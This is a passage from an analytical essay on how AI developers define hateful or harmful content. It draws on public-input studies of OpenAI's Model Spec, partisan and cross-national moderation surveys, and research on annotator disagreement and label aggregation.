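Another way to make a list fairer is to ask the people it will affect. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, with roughly a third of the participants in the United States. For each of several prompts, participants ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements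 clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement does not mean that participants endorsed OpenAI's rules. They did not have to read the Model Spec, and OpenAI chose the prompts. The model that applied the Spec had also learned from data on human preferences, which may have raised the agreement. Participants had to read English, and OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* had already reported that people recruited online could be unusually optimistic about AI.

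OpenAI also kept the final decision. It adopted some changes and postponed or rejected others, and it said that proposals to change rules higher in its hierarchy were less likely to succeed. The rejected ideas included looser rules on erotica and tailored political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). OpenAI explained that the study recorded individual preferences on specific prompts, and that participants had not necessarily considered wider dangers such as large-scale political persuasion. That is a fair point, but it means the public was advising the company and had the least influence over top-level rules such as the one on hate.

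In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the participants' reasons in more detail. Participants rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt from −10 to 10 and could add their own. One prompt came from an imaginary manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. On balance, participants favoured a clear moral objection, but also a neutral tone that did not scold the manager. OpenAI's researchers published one version of the data that keeps such conflicts and another that reduces the criteria for each prompt to about four compatible ones. For the manager's prompt, the shorter version includes challenging the stereotype and warning of the legal risks, but omits the neutral tone. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

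Dominant views can be unjust. In a country where most people want to punish homosexuality, a rule based on a survey might treat a defence of gay relationships as harmful. Requiring equal approval from left and right would not help if both sides shared the prejudice.

Supporters of public input can answer that it should have limits, with basic rights protected from any vote, as they are in many constitutions. The public could then decide questions those rights don't settle, such as how bluntly a model should criticise the manager. OpenAI's hierarchy has a similar structure, although the company sets the limits itself. Taking those limits from human rights law would reduce the company's discretion only if it also accepted an outside body's interpretation of that law.

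### Letting users and businesses set the threshold

People who disagree about a threshold don't always need to share one. A crime novelist may want graphic violence and a primary school may want none, and a developer can give each a different setting. Microsoft's customers already choose the severity at which its filter blocks text, and Qwen's classifier labels disputed cases "controversial" so that whoever runs it can decide how to treat them. Drawing on lessons from social media, Appel recommends giving AI users more choice. User choice also fits Kaye's test of necessity, because a filter that adults can turn off is less restrictive than a mandatory one.

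The February 2025 Model Spec lets businesses customise OpenAI's models within fixed bounds. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* explains that a business's instructions take priority over the user's, but not over OpenAI's own rules. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that a business can adjust the model's style, content preferences and role, but cannot present it as neutral while secretly promoting an agenda. This gives businesses more choice than users, and an employee whose company has chosen a strict filter may be unable to relax it.

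Letting users choose their own filters also fails to protect other people. Someone who turns off a hate filter agrees to see abusive text, but may then put it through the letterbox of a neighbour who did not. A model that mirrors each user's politics creates a similar problem if it helps people with violent views express them more persuasively.

The usual solution is to let people adjust all the rules except those that protect third parties. In the February 2025 Model Spec, no business or user could unlock sexual content involving minors or the targeted manipulation of political views, while erotica and gore were allowed in suitable contexts. The division works well for gory fiction, which mainly affects the people who choose to read it.

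Hate speech is harder to classify, because the same paragraph may be dialogue in a novel or a leaflet meant to frighten a family. Users cannot change OpenAI's hate rule. This protects the family, but it also means that adjustable settings do not help settle the dispute over how OpenAI defines hate. A developer could instead let users unlock hateful language in fiction and quotation while keeping a fixed ban on hateful language aimed at real people, but it would then have to decide whether a speech about immigration falls under the ban.

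## Whether left and right agree on what counts as harmful

People who think a core of harm categories is politically neutral assume that the left and right recognise the same harms. Critics reply that this agreement ends as soon as someone has to interpret a rule. Surveys and experiments can test both claims, although most are about social media posts and many cover only the United States.

### What Democrats and Republicans would remove

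Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, asked 3,357 Americans in December 2023 what they would do if they ran a social media platform. Each participant read about four sets of posts aimed at a racial or ethnic group, then decided whether to remove the posts and whether to suspend or ban the account. The researchers used a conjoint design, randomly varying several features so that they could estimate the effect of each one separately. These features were the target (Black people, White people, Jews or Palestinians), the poster's party and position (private citizen, elected official or college professor), and the severity of the language, which ran from criticism through incivility and dehumanisation to incitement.

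Participants removed posts attacking Black people 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for Jews, 54.8% for Palestinians and 54.6% for White people. Both parties were more willing to remove attacks on Black people and Jews than on White people, although the researchers had expected Republicans to be most willing to remove those on White people. The parties differed only on Palestinians, with Democrats more willing to remove attacks on them than on White people and Republicans treating the two groups alike.

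The author's identity made little difference. Neither Democrats nor Republicans were harsher on the other party's supporters, and Republicans were no harsher on professors than on anyone else. Democrats were more likely to suspend elected officials than private citizens. Severity mattered to both parties, though more to Democrats.

Democrats were also more willing to act, usually by 10 to 20 percentage points. The gap ranged from 4.1 points for suspending an account that had merely criticised a group to 24.9 points for removing dehumanising posts. Democrats were more willing than Republicans to remove even attacks on White people and posts by Democrats, which counts against the suspicion that Democratic voters support hate speech rules only to protect their own coalition. Solomon and colleagues similarly think Republicans' reluctance looks fairly principled, although they note that people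 sometimes invoke free speech to excuse prejudice.

Majorities in both parties (64% to 85%, depending on the party) would suspend or ban an account that posted violent speech. The exact figures warrant some caution, because in an earlier experiment by Pradel and colleagues, under 30% of people would suspend an account for threatening gay and transgender people.

### Priorities and thresholds

These results combine agreement about priorities, meaning which attacks most deserve removal, with disagreement about the threshold for removal. An average can't distinguish the two, as these invented removal rates show:

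| Posts attacking | Left | Right, if only thresholds differ | Right, if priorities differ too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| Group B | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| Group C | 60% | 45% | 55% |
| Average | 65% | 50% | 50% |

In both versions, the right's average removal rate is 15 points lower than the left's. If only thresholds differ, the two sides rank the groups in the same order, and a platform could satisfy the right by raising its threshold for everyone. If priorities differ too, the right ranks the groups in the opposite order from the left. The right would then still complain that the platform protects the wrong people, even if it raised its threshold.

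Apart from the result on Palestinians, the real data look like the version in which only thresholds differ. A developer could therefore protect racial groups that both parties agree to protect and still face a partisan dispute over how severe an attack must be to count as harmful. A threshold halfway between the parties' preferences would be the kind of compromise Rawls warned against.

The parties also misjudged each other. After making their own decisions, participants predicted what typical Republicans and Democrats would do. Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on White people and underestimated how often they would remove attacks on Black people. Republicans underestimated how willing Democrats would be to remove attacks on White people and, by a wide margin, on Jews. People with these beliefs may suspect a partisan motive behind a rule even when both parties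 share its priorities.

The experiment left out women, Muslims, immigrants, and gay and transgender people, who are the subject of many current disputes about speech. The researchers also fixed the target and severity of each set of posts in advance, so participants never had to decide whether an ambiguous sentence attacked a group. Disputes about hate speech are often about that question.

### An extreme post in ten countries

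*Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) covered some of the missing groups and nine more countries. Its 13,475 participants saw a post that called for its targets to be punished and added, "We are not doing enough to rid us of those filthy animals." Participants were randomly told that the post's author was attacking someone for their ethnicity or skin colour, their gender or their sexual orientation. They could leave the post up, label it, reduce its audience, remove it or suspend the account.

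Overall, 72.4% chose removal or suspension and only 6.9% would have done nothing. Support for removal or suspension ranged from 56.1% in the United States to 82.1% in France. The target made little difference in the combined results, but Americans were less likely to want removal or suspension when the post attacked someone's gender (47.9%) than when it attacked their ethnicity or sexual orientation (about 60%).

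In most of the countries, people on the right were less willing than people on the left to remove the post. The gap between people near the two ends of each country's political scale ranged from 14 percentage points in France to 24 in the United Kingdom, but there was no significant gap in South Africa or Slovakia. In France, Greece and Germany, support for removal fell fairly steadily from left to right, while in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States it stayed high on the left and dropped sharply to the right of centre.

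The French results also show a difference in priorities. Ideology mattered little there for posts attacking gender or sexual orientation, but people on the right were less willing to remove a post attacking an ethnic group. In Sweden, left and right agreed about the attack on sexual orientation but disagreed about the attacks on gender and on an ethnic group. The shared priorities that Solomon and colleagues found among Americans may therefore not hold for other countries or other groups.

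People's views on free speech predicted their answers more consistently than their politics did. Earlier in the survey, participants had indicated on a scale whether they cared more about free speech or protection from harm. Support for removal differed between people near opposite ends of that scale by 11 points in Slovakia and by 30 in Sweden and the United States, and the difference was significant in all ten countries. This is partly expected, because the question about values is close to asking whether platforms should remove harmful posts. But it also shows that people in the same political camp disagree about removal. Among people who put protection from harm first, support for removal was strong whatever their politics.

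Theocharis and colleagues chose an extreme post so that people in every country would recognise it as hateful. They adapted it from an example that X had used to illustrate a violation of its own rules. Their results are therefore good evidence about the most severe cases, but they can't show how people would judge a milder post. Even for this post, 14.4% of Americans would have done nothing.

People also broadly agree when asked general questions about violence. In YouGov's *Free Speech & Late Night Comedy* (2025), a survey of 1,083 Americans, 81% said that society should discourage people from advocating violence, and 72% wanted to make such advocacy illegal. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, says the agreement on discouraging calls to violence crosses party lines. But 67% in the same survey agreed that "ugly", "gross" and "evil" speech is all protected by the First Amendment,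 so at least 39% agreed both with that and with a ban on advocating violence. The two positions are hard to reconcile, which suggests that people endorse broad principles without having decided when one should override another.

### Opinions that one side calls hateful

Milder statements produce much larger disagreements. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The State of Free Speech and Tolerance 2017* (2017) reported how Americans classified several political opinions. For some opinions it gave the share who called them hate speech, and for others the share who called them hateful or offensive, which is an easier standard to meet.

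| Statement | Judgement | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people have a mental disorder | Hate speech | 59% | 17% |
| The police are racist | Hate speech | 17% | 39% |
| Illegal immigrants should be deported | Hateful or offensive | 80% | 36% |
| Women should not fight in combat roles | Hateful or offensive | 87% | 47% |
| Homosexuality is a sin | Hateful or offensive | 90% | 47% |

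Liberals objected less often than conservatives to the statement about the police, so a lower threshold for objecting among liberals doesn't fully explain the difference between the two sides. At least for these opinions, they also disagree about which groups need protection and from what. Most hate speech rules match the liberal position on the police statement, since they don't list occupations such as policing among the protected characteristics.

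The Cato Institute concludes that regulating offensive speech would shut down debate, because some people find hateful what others see as a policy preference. That concern is fair for a rule broad enough to cover all five statements, but less so for a rule on threats, which would cover none of them. Calling a statement offensive also doesn't mean wanting it removed, since 59% of the institute's respondents opposed banning hate speech in public.

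The survey is old, but a more recent poll by FIRE found a similar pattern. When people had to pick the most offensive idea from a list, Democrats most often chose "January 6th was a peaceful protest" (21%), and Republicans most often chose "All whites are racist oppressors" (25%). Both parties also put the claim that America deserved the 9/11 attacks near the top. Because respondents could choose only one idea, the poll shows which idea they found most offensive but not which others they also found offensive.

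### False headlines

Americans seem to disagree even more about removing false content than about removing hateful content, even though fact-checkers can test whether a claim is false. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, surveyed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2021. They showed each person two political headlines, one favourable to each party, and said fact-checkers had established that both were false. One claimed that President Biden had broken his own mask mandate hours after signing it. Democrats wanted the platform to remove a false headline 69% of the time, and Republicans 34%. Republicans called its removal censorship 65% of the time, and Democrats 29%.

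The gap could exist because Republicans believed more of the headlines, because either party wanted to keep falsehoods that helped its own side, or because the parties disagree about whether platforms should remove falsehoods at all. Participants rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate, even though fact-checkers had judged them false. But among participants who accepted that a headline was false, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed.

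Democrats showed some favouritism. They wanted to remove 75% of the false headlines that suited Republicans and 64% of those that suited their own party, while Republicans wanted to remove about a third of each. This 11-point difference is much smaller than the gap between the parties, so most of the conflict was about whether to remove falsehoods at all. Even if a developer found a test of falsehood that both parties accept, they could therefore still disagree about the rule on misinformation.

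These preferences can change. Appel and colleagues cite research from about fifteen years earlier in which Democrats cared more than Republicans about protecting free speech. According to the Pew Research Center (2025), the share of Republicans who think elected officials should avoid heated language rose from 56% in early 2024 to 75% in 2025, while the share of Democrats stayed at 83%. Wanting politicians to avoid heated language is different from wanting a platform to remove their posts. Still, a threshold set midway between the parties in one year could favour one of them a few years later.

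### The politics of annotators

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested whether annotators' politics affected how they judged borderline cases. In one study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they seemed. In another, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six people rating each. The researchers gave no definition of toxicity because they wanted the annotators' own views.

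Conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did, with a correlation of −0.44 in the larger group, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Some of these posts, such as "Where is white history month?", were closer to political complaint than to abuse. Conservatives rated swearing as more offensive than liberals did, although this correlation was weaker, at 0.17. In the second study, they also rated posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, as more offensive and more racist. As in the Cato Institute's survey, which side was stricter depended on the content. A classifier trained mostly on liberals' labels would therefore be stricter about some kinds of text, and more lenient about others, than one trained on conservatives' labels.

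Annotators' scores on a scale of racist beliefs predicted their ratings of the anti-Black posts better than their politics did. But the scale counts denying that racial inequality exists as a racist belief, and some conservatives would call that a political opinion, so the scale may partly measure political disagreement.

Sap and colleagues also compared their annotators with the Perspective classifier. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from annotators who scored high on the racist beliefs scale and at 0.17 with ratings from those who scored low. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they call the comparison a pilot.

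More recent research makes politics look less important on its own. *Who and What?* (2026) reanalysed annotators' ratings in two existing datasets. After accounting for the language of each text, such as slurs and vulgar expressions, it found that no single annotator characteristic had a reliable effect in either dataset. In one of them, though, the effect of ideology depended on age. Older conservatives tended to find texts less offensive than younger conservatives did, while older liberals tended to find them more offensive than younger liberals did. A company that balanced its annotators by party but recruited mainly young people could miss much of this disagreement.

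For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 34 Americans label 1,000 posts about the 2024 election. They reported that political ideology shaped how people used the labels, but 34 annotators are too few to establish how liberals and conservatives differ in general. The study's definition of hate speech also included false statements that damage someone's reputation, so an annotator's loyalty to a candidate could easily affect the label.

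### Judgements of AI models

Some of the most direct evidence on AI comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,095 Americans and Germans rated answers that a model without safety filtering had given to prompts about gender. Political leaning had no significant effect on how toxic people found the answers, whereas men rated them as less toxic than women did. Conservatives found the answers more sensitive and more emotionally aware than liberals did. The sample included too few conservatives to rule out a modest political difference in toxicity ratings.

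Members of the same political camp often disagreed. Agreement about toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, well short of the usual standard of 0.667. "The conservative view" of an answer is therefore an average of very different opinions, and a developer that consulted a few conservatives could easily get an unrepresentative result.

The researchers then trained models on each camp's ratings of emotional awareness, a quality the two camps had judged differently. The models trained on liberals' ratings later scored slightly higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, but they were no less toxic.

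For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 about what mattered when choosing an AI service. On a scale from 1 to 7, measures to stop the AI producing "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content" scored 5.65 in the United States and 5.29 in Germany. People on the left rated these measures as more important, as did supporters of the Democrats and the German Greens.

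People who strongly supported free speech also gave safety measures slightly more importance, although such people usually resist moderation on social media. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that the public may not regard a model's output as human speech. If so, AI developers may be able to restrict more than platforms can before free speech supporters object. However, the question did not define "harmful". A conservative and a liberal could both give safety a 7 while thinking of different content, so the survey measures support for a list of harms rather than agreement about what should be on it.

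### A study of borderline cases

The evidence shows that left and right broadly agree that violent threats and the crudest dehumanising abuse are harmful, but disagree considerably about how strictly to police them. American voters on both sides also agree on most of their priorities among racial groups. They disagree about statements that are also political opinions, such as those about deportation, gender or the police, and each side objects to different ones. There is least evidence about the cases in between, which cause much of the trouble for a hate speech rule.

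*Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) offers a good model for studying them. In 2019, the researchers showed 2,622 Germans and Americans realistic posts that ranged from mild to extreme. Only 2% of Americans and 5% of Germans found "Women are just different from men" very or extremely hateful, compared with 83% and 87% for "Women should be killed". One of the milder posts was "Muslims should be banned from coming into our country", which is close to the proposal used as a test case since the first section. Severity influenced people's judgements most, but partisans also favoured their own camp. Solomon and colleagues found no such favouritism, perhaps because the posts they tested attacked racial and ethnic groups, while some of Munzert and colleagues' posts attacked liberals or conservatives.

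A decisive study would use requests to an AI model as well as posts, and most of its examples would be cases whose harmfulness is disputed. Liberals and conservatives would each propose some of them, so that neither side chose all the test cases. Many would be pairs that differed only in the target, such as a joke about evangelical Christians and the same joke about Muslims. For each example, participants would say how harmful it was, whether it fitted a written definition of the category, and whether a model should refuse, answer with a warning or simply answer. These questions should be separate because someone may find a joke hateful and still want the model to write it.

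The study should also give only half the participants the written definition, to see whether precise wording brings the two sides closer together. It could measure how broadly each participant defines harm in general, too. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* presents a questionnaire for this and suggests that such differences may contribute to conflict between liberals and conservatives.

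The analysis would compare the percentages of liberals and conservatives who wanted the model to refuse each request. If both sides ranked the borderline requests in nearly the same order, but one consistently wanted more refusals, the category would reflect shared priorities and the two sides would disagree only about the threshold. If the rankings differed on many requests, with liberals wanting to refuse some that conservatives would allow and vice versa, no threshold could satisfy both sides, and the category's definition would favour one of them whichever threshold the developer chose.

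## Whether annotators in different countries agree

Safety classifiers learn from annotators' labels, and a company may use the same classifier in many countries. The ten-country survey in the previous section used a post so extreme that majorities in every country wanted it removed. Annotators mostly label milder material, and they often disagree about it with people in other countries and in their own. It is harder to tell how much of this disagreement is political.

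### From definition to label

Annotation starts with guidelines, which may be a single sentence or many pages long. Usually three to five people then label each example, and developers normally train the classifier on the label that most of them chose. If two people call a post hateful and a third calls it merely offensive, the training data will list the post as hateful and leave out the third opinion.

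In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined how often annotators disagreed in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about 48.7% of the posts in the training set. In the test set, all three annotators found 42.6% of the disputed posts objectionable but only some found them hateful, so much of the disagreement was about whether a post was hateful or only offensive.

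The researchers trained a classifier on the majority labels. It reproduced about 80% of the labels on unanimous posts but only 58% on disputed ones. When it mislabelled a post on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was still 71%. They also trained a version on the proportion of votes, so that a 2–1 vote for "hateful" counted as 67% hateful. This version was less confident in its mistakes but not significantly more accurate. These results partly reflect the test, which treats the majority label as correct even though three other annotators might have voted the other way.

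Discarding minority opinions can also change how a language model behaves. In the study of American and German raters described earlier, Ali and colleagues found that models trained on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on majority votes. Keeping every rating also provides more training examples, which may explain part of the improvement. Raters gave different scores to 85.3% of the answers, but even a 4 and a 5 on the five-point scale count as disagreement.

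### Krippendorff's alpha

The percentage of labels on which people agree can be misleading, because they would sometimes agree even if they labelled at random. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that researchers observe, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement they would expect by chance, *D*ₑ:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose three annotators label four posts:

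| Post | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Pairs who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | Hateful | Hateful | Not hateful | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | Not hateful | Not hateful | Not hateful | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | Not hateful | Not hateful | Hateful | 2 of 3 |

Four of the 12 pairs disagree, so *D*ₒ is 0.33. *D*ₑ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the 12 differ. Six are "hateful" and six are "not hateful", so whichever label is drawn first, six of the remaining 11 differ from it. *D*ₑ is therefore 6/11, or 0.55, and alpha is 1 − 0.33/0.55, or about 0.39. The annotators agree two thirds of the time, but their alpha is well below the usual standard of 0.667.

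Alpha also depends on the mix of posts. If the annotators had all called post 3 hateful and split 2–1 in favour of "hateful" on post 4, the same number of pairs would disagree. But ten of the 12 labels would be "hateful", so chance alone would produce less disagreement (*D*ₑ = 0.30), and alpha would fall to −0.10. A low alpha may therefore mean only that a dataset contains few harmless examples.

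### The same material in different countries

Agreement is modest even among people who label posts from a single language or country. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement among annotators who sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. Kappa was 0.50 overall, and ranged from 0.36 to 0.65 across languages and from 0.50 to 0.64 across samples from English-speaking countries.

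Researchers can compare countries directly only if people in each one label the same material. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) did this in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* with CREHate, a dataset of 980 posts from an existing, mostly North American collection and 600 that they gathered from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) extended the method to memes in *Multi3Hate*, translating the English captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. Both teams showed annotators the United Nations' definition of hate speech, collected at least five votes per item in each country, and used the majority vote as that country's label.

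| | Lee and colleagues | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,580 English posts | 300 memes in five languages |
| Countries | Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa, United States | China, Germany, India, Mexico, United States |
| All five countries agreed | 56.2% of posts | 44% of memes |
| Average agreement between two countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Closest pair | Australia and Britain, 83.7% | Germany and the United States, 78% |
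| Most distant pair | Singapore and South Africa, 74.0% | India and the United States, 67% |
| Alpha within each country | 0.34 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.47 |

Chinese annotators called about 63% of the memes hateful and Americans 51%, with Indians (60%), Germans (59%) and Mexicans (55%) in between. These totals could differ because some countries have a lower threshold for calling a meme hateful, but the countries also disagreed more about some subjects than others. On average, two countries agreed on 78% of the memes about religion but only 61% of those in the LGBTQ+ category. China and the United States agreed on just 42% of that category, below the 50% expected if both had answered at random. However, all the memes in the category were about transgender people and used only three images, so a few jokes could account for much of the result.

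People in different countries agree more about the gravest harms. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, cite an eight-country study by Jiang and colleagues in which views on sexually explicit language varied widely between countries, but people in all of them considered support for mass murder or human trafficking very harmful. AI models used to judge safety show a similar pattern. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), they agreed more closely on violence than on other subjects.

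### How much is due to nationality

Two panels drawn from the same country would also disagree sometimes. If 60% of a population considers a post hateful, a randomly chosen panel of five would still vote "not hateful" about 32% of the time, and two such panels would reach different verdicts about 43% of the time. A difference between two countries' labels may therefore reflect only who happened to be on each panel.

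To measure how much disagreement came from differences between individuals, both teams formed panels of five at random from annotators in all countries and compared the verdicts of two such panels. These mixed panels disagreed on about 19% of the posts in CREHate, while pairs of countries disagreed on about 21%. For the memes in Multi3Hate, the figures were 21% and 26%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences between individuals, and nationality added a few percentage points on average. The effect of nationality varied by pair. India and the United States disagreed on 33% of the memes, but Australians and Britons disagreed less than mixed panels did.

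Some of the apparent effect of nationality may come from how annotators were recruited. Lee and colleagues recruited their Singaporean annotators through one company, their American ones through another and the rest through a third. Singapore's labels differed most from the others, but the difference in recruitment might explain this, as the researchers acknowledge. Bui and colleagues used one recruitment service for all their annotators, though they accepted some Indian and Chinese annotators who lived abroad.

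Country is also a crude measure of culture. *DVMap* (2026) analysed answers to the World Values Survey and found that religion, income or occupation can predict people's values in some areas much better than country can. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes mixed attitudes within smaller communities towards reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group have adopted for their own use.

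### One post under two majorities

One post in CREHate reads "A pikey calling someone uneducated. The irony is painful." "Pikey" is a British insult for Travellers and Roma. Most of the British annotators labelled the post hateful, but most of the Australian annotators did not. A company that operates in both countries could apply a different label in each, but most training datasets allow only one label per post.

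The effect of combining countries is easier to see with invented votes on the post from the first section, which calls for barring all members of a religion from entering the country:

| Annotators | Hateful | Not hateful | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4 | 1 | Hateful |
| Country B | 2 | 3 | Not hateful |
| Both together | 6 | 4 | Hateful |

If the developer pools the votes, the post is labelled hateful in the training data. A classifier trained on many such examples will learn to flag similar posts in both countries, although most annotators in country B would not have flagged this one. It can't learn that the countries disagreed, because the pooled data don't record the disagreement.

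The label also depends on where the developer recruits annotators. If 80% of annotators in country A and 40% in country B would call the post hateful, a majority of the combined pool will call it hateful when more than a quarter of them come from country A. A developer who hires 90% of its annotators in country B, perhaps because wages are lower there, will get the opposite label under the same definition.

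The developer could instead keep each country's label as a separate training example. The training data would then label the same text once as hateful and once as not hateful, and the classifier would give it about a 50% probability of being hateful. This reflects the dispute more accurately, but it leaves the decision to whoever sets the threshold for blocking. A third option is to include the country in the classifier's input so that it can learn a different answer for each, which requires training data from each country. When Lee and colleagues simply named a country in their instructions to GPT-4, a model from 2023, its labels matched that country's no better than before.

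### Offence in 21 countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) compared many more countries in *D3CODE*. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate the offensiveness of English social media comments on a five-point scale. At least three people in every region rated each comment. Participants also completed a questionnaire about six moral values, including care, equality, loyalty and purity.

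Agreement within each region was very low, between 0.09 and 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. One reason is that the researchers chose half the comments because earlier annotators had been divided about them. In most regions, people still agreed with one another more than with outsiders. This difference was largest in sub-Saharan Africa and North America, and there was none in the region that included China. When the researchers grouped people by moral values instead of region, one group was more cohesive than any region, but members of another agreed with one another less than with outsiders.

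Annotators from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religious group or a group defined by gender or sexual orientation. One comment complained about transgender athletes and students and blamed feminism. Majorities in the Arab region, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, but majorities in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian region and the Chinese region did not. The regions do not divide simply into liberal and conservative societies. Some people may have objected to the comment's hostility and others to its subject, so even majorities that gave it the same label may have had different reasons.

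Participants could also choose "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose it about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese region. North Americans are unlikely to have understood English comments less well than people in other regions. They may have been more willing to admit confusion, in which case some ratings from other regions were guesses.

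Davani and colleagues warn against using their results to set platform policies. If people in one region find more comments offensive, it doesn't follow that platforms should have stricter rules there, or that those people's labels are more correct.

### Who finds a chatbot unsafe

People assessing a chatbot's safety have to judge bad advice, misinformation and political bias as well as offensiveness. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides unusually many judgements of conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. In one set, 173 people in India and the United States rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. In the other, 123 Americans from a range of age and ethnic groups each rated the same 350 conversations. The published analysis concentrates on this second set, so it is mainly about differences between Americans.

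A conversation counted as unsafe for a rater who answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. The politics question was whether the chatbot had engaged with a controversial topic or played one down. Two raters could therefore disagree about "safety" because they disagreed about whether a chatbot should stay out of politics.

The researchers also had safety specialists label the 350 conversations. The specialists and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of them. In nearly all of these cases, the specialists called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. Replacing the specialists with a majority vote would have produced a more permissive standard. Aroyo and colleagues admit that they cannot fully separate sincere differences of belief from mistakes and badly designed questions.

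In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in the same 350 conversations. For each rater, they built a simple model that predicted the person's labels from features of the conversation, such as a mention of a weapon or the chatbot changing the subject. They then compared the rules these models learned with rules learned from the specialists' labels.

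Some raters misunderstood the task and marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user had said, when they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response. Others exposed a gap in the policy, which did not specify whether changing the subject was an adequate response to a harmful remark. Ratings also differed between groups. When a user claimed that the Earth was flat and the chatbot replied kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest, millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

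Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's, so that the combined model flags anything one of these groups considers harmful. But their models can only learn reasons to call a response unsafe, so the combined standard could only become stricter, and a group that thinks the majority flags too much would have no influence on it. Since Republicans generally want platforms to remove less than Democrats do, a similar method could favour one party if developers applied it to political groups.

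### Categories that fact-checkers helped to write

In most of these studies, annotators applied or judged categories that someone else had chosen. *Ethical Scaling for Content Moderation* (Udupa, Maronikolakis and colleagues, 2022) describes AI4Dignity, a project that let annotators help change the categories. Fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya collected social media posts from their own countries and sorted them into derogatory speech, which is demeaning but can stay online; exclusionary speech, which shuts out a group; and dangerous speech, which creates an imminent risk of violence.

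The researchers had drafted a list of groups that such speech might target, but the fact-checkers found that the list did not fit their countries. Brazilians asked for women to be added because online misogyny was so severe. Kenyans explained that "ethnic minorities" missed the main problem, since much of the abuse concerned the Kikuyu and Kalenjin, both large groups. The researchers added "large ethnic groups" and had more than half the Kenyan posts labelled again. Germans wanted refugees listed separately from immigrants, but the researchers did not manage to do this.

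Abuse of politicians caused another dispute. The researchers had listed politicians as targets only of derogatory speech, the mildest category, to allow rude criticism of the powerful. A Kenyan fact-checker objected that an attack on a politician could also be an attack on the politician's ethnic group. The researchers agreed to treat attacks on politicians who were women, Muslims or Dalits (a historically oppressed caste group in India) as exclusionary when they targeted the wider group. The same insult could therefore be classed as more serious against a Dalit politician than against an upper-caste rival.

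In the state of Kerala, right-wing activists are a minority, and Communist Party members often attack them online. An Indian fact-checker asked Udupa and colleagues whether these attacks counted as speech against a minority. The researchers immediately answered that they did not, and that dehumanising speech by right-wing groups deserved no protection. This answer depended on their opinion of the right, so a conservative in Kerala would have good reason to call it partisan, though many people would agree that the list of target groups should protect ethnic and religious groups but not political movements. Udupa and colleagues openly describe the list as a political choice, and they selected fact-checkers committed to social justice.

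Local participation did not produce much agreement either. When two fact-checkers from the same country labelled the same posts, alpha averaged 0.24. All the posts were extreme in some way, so the fact-checkers had to agree on the type of extreme speech, which is harder than separating hateful posts from harmless ones.

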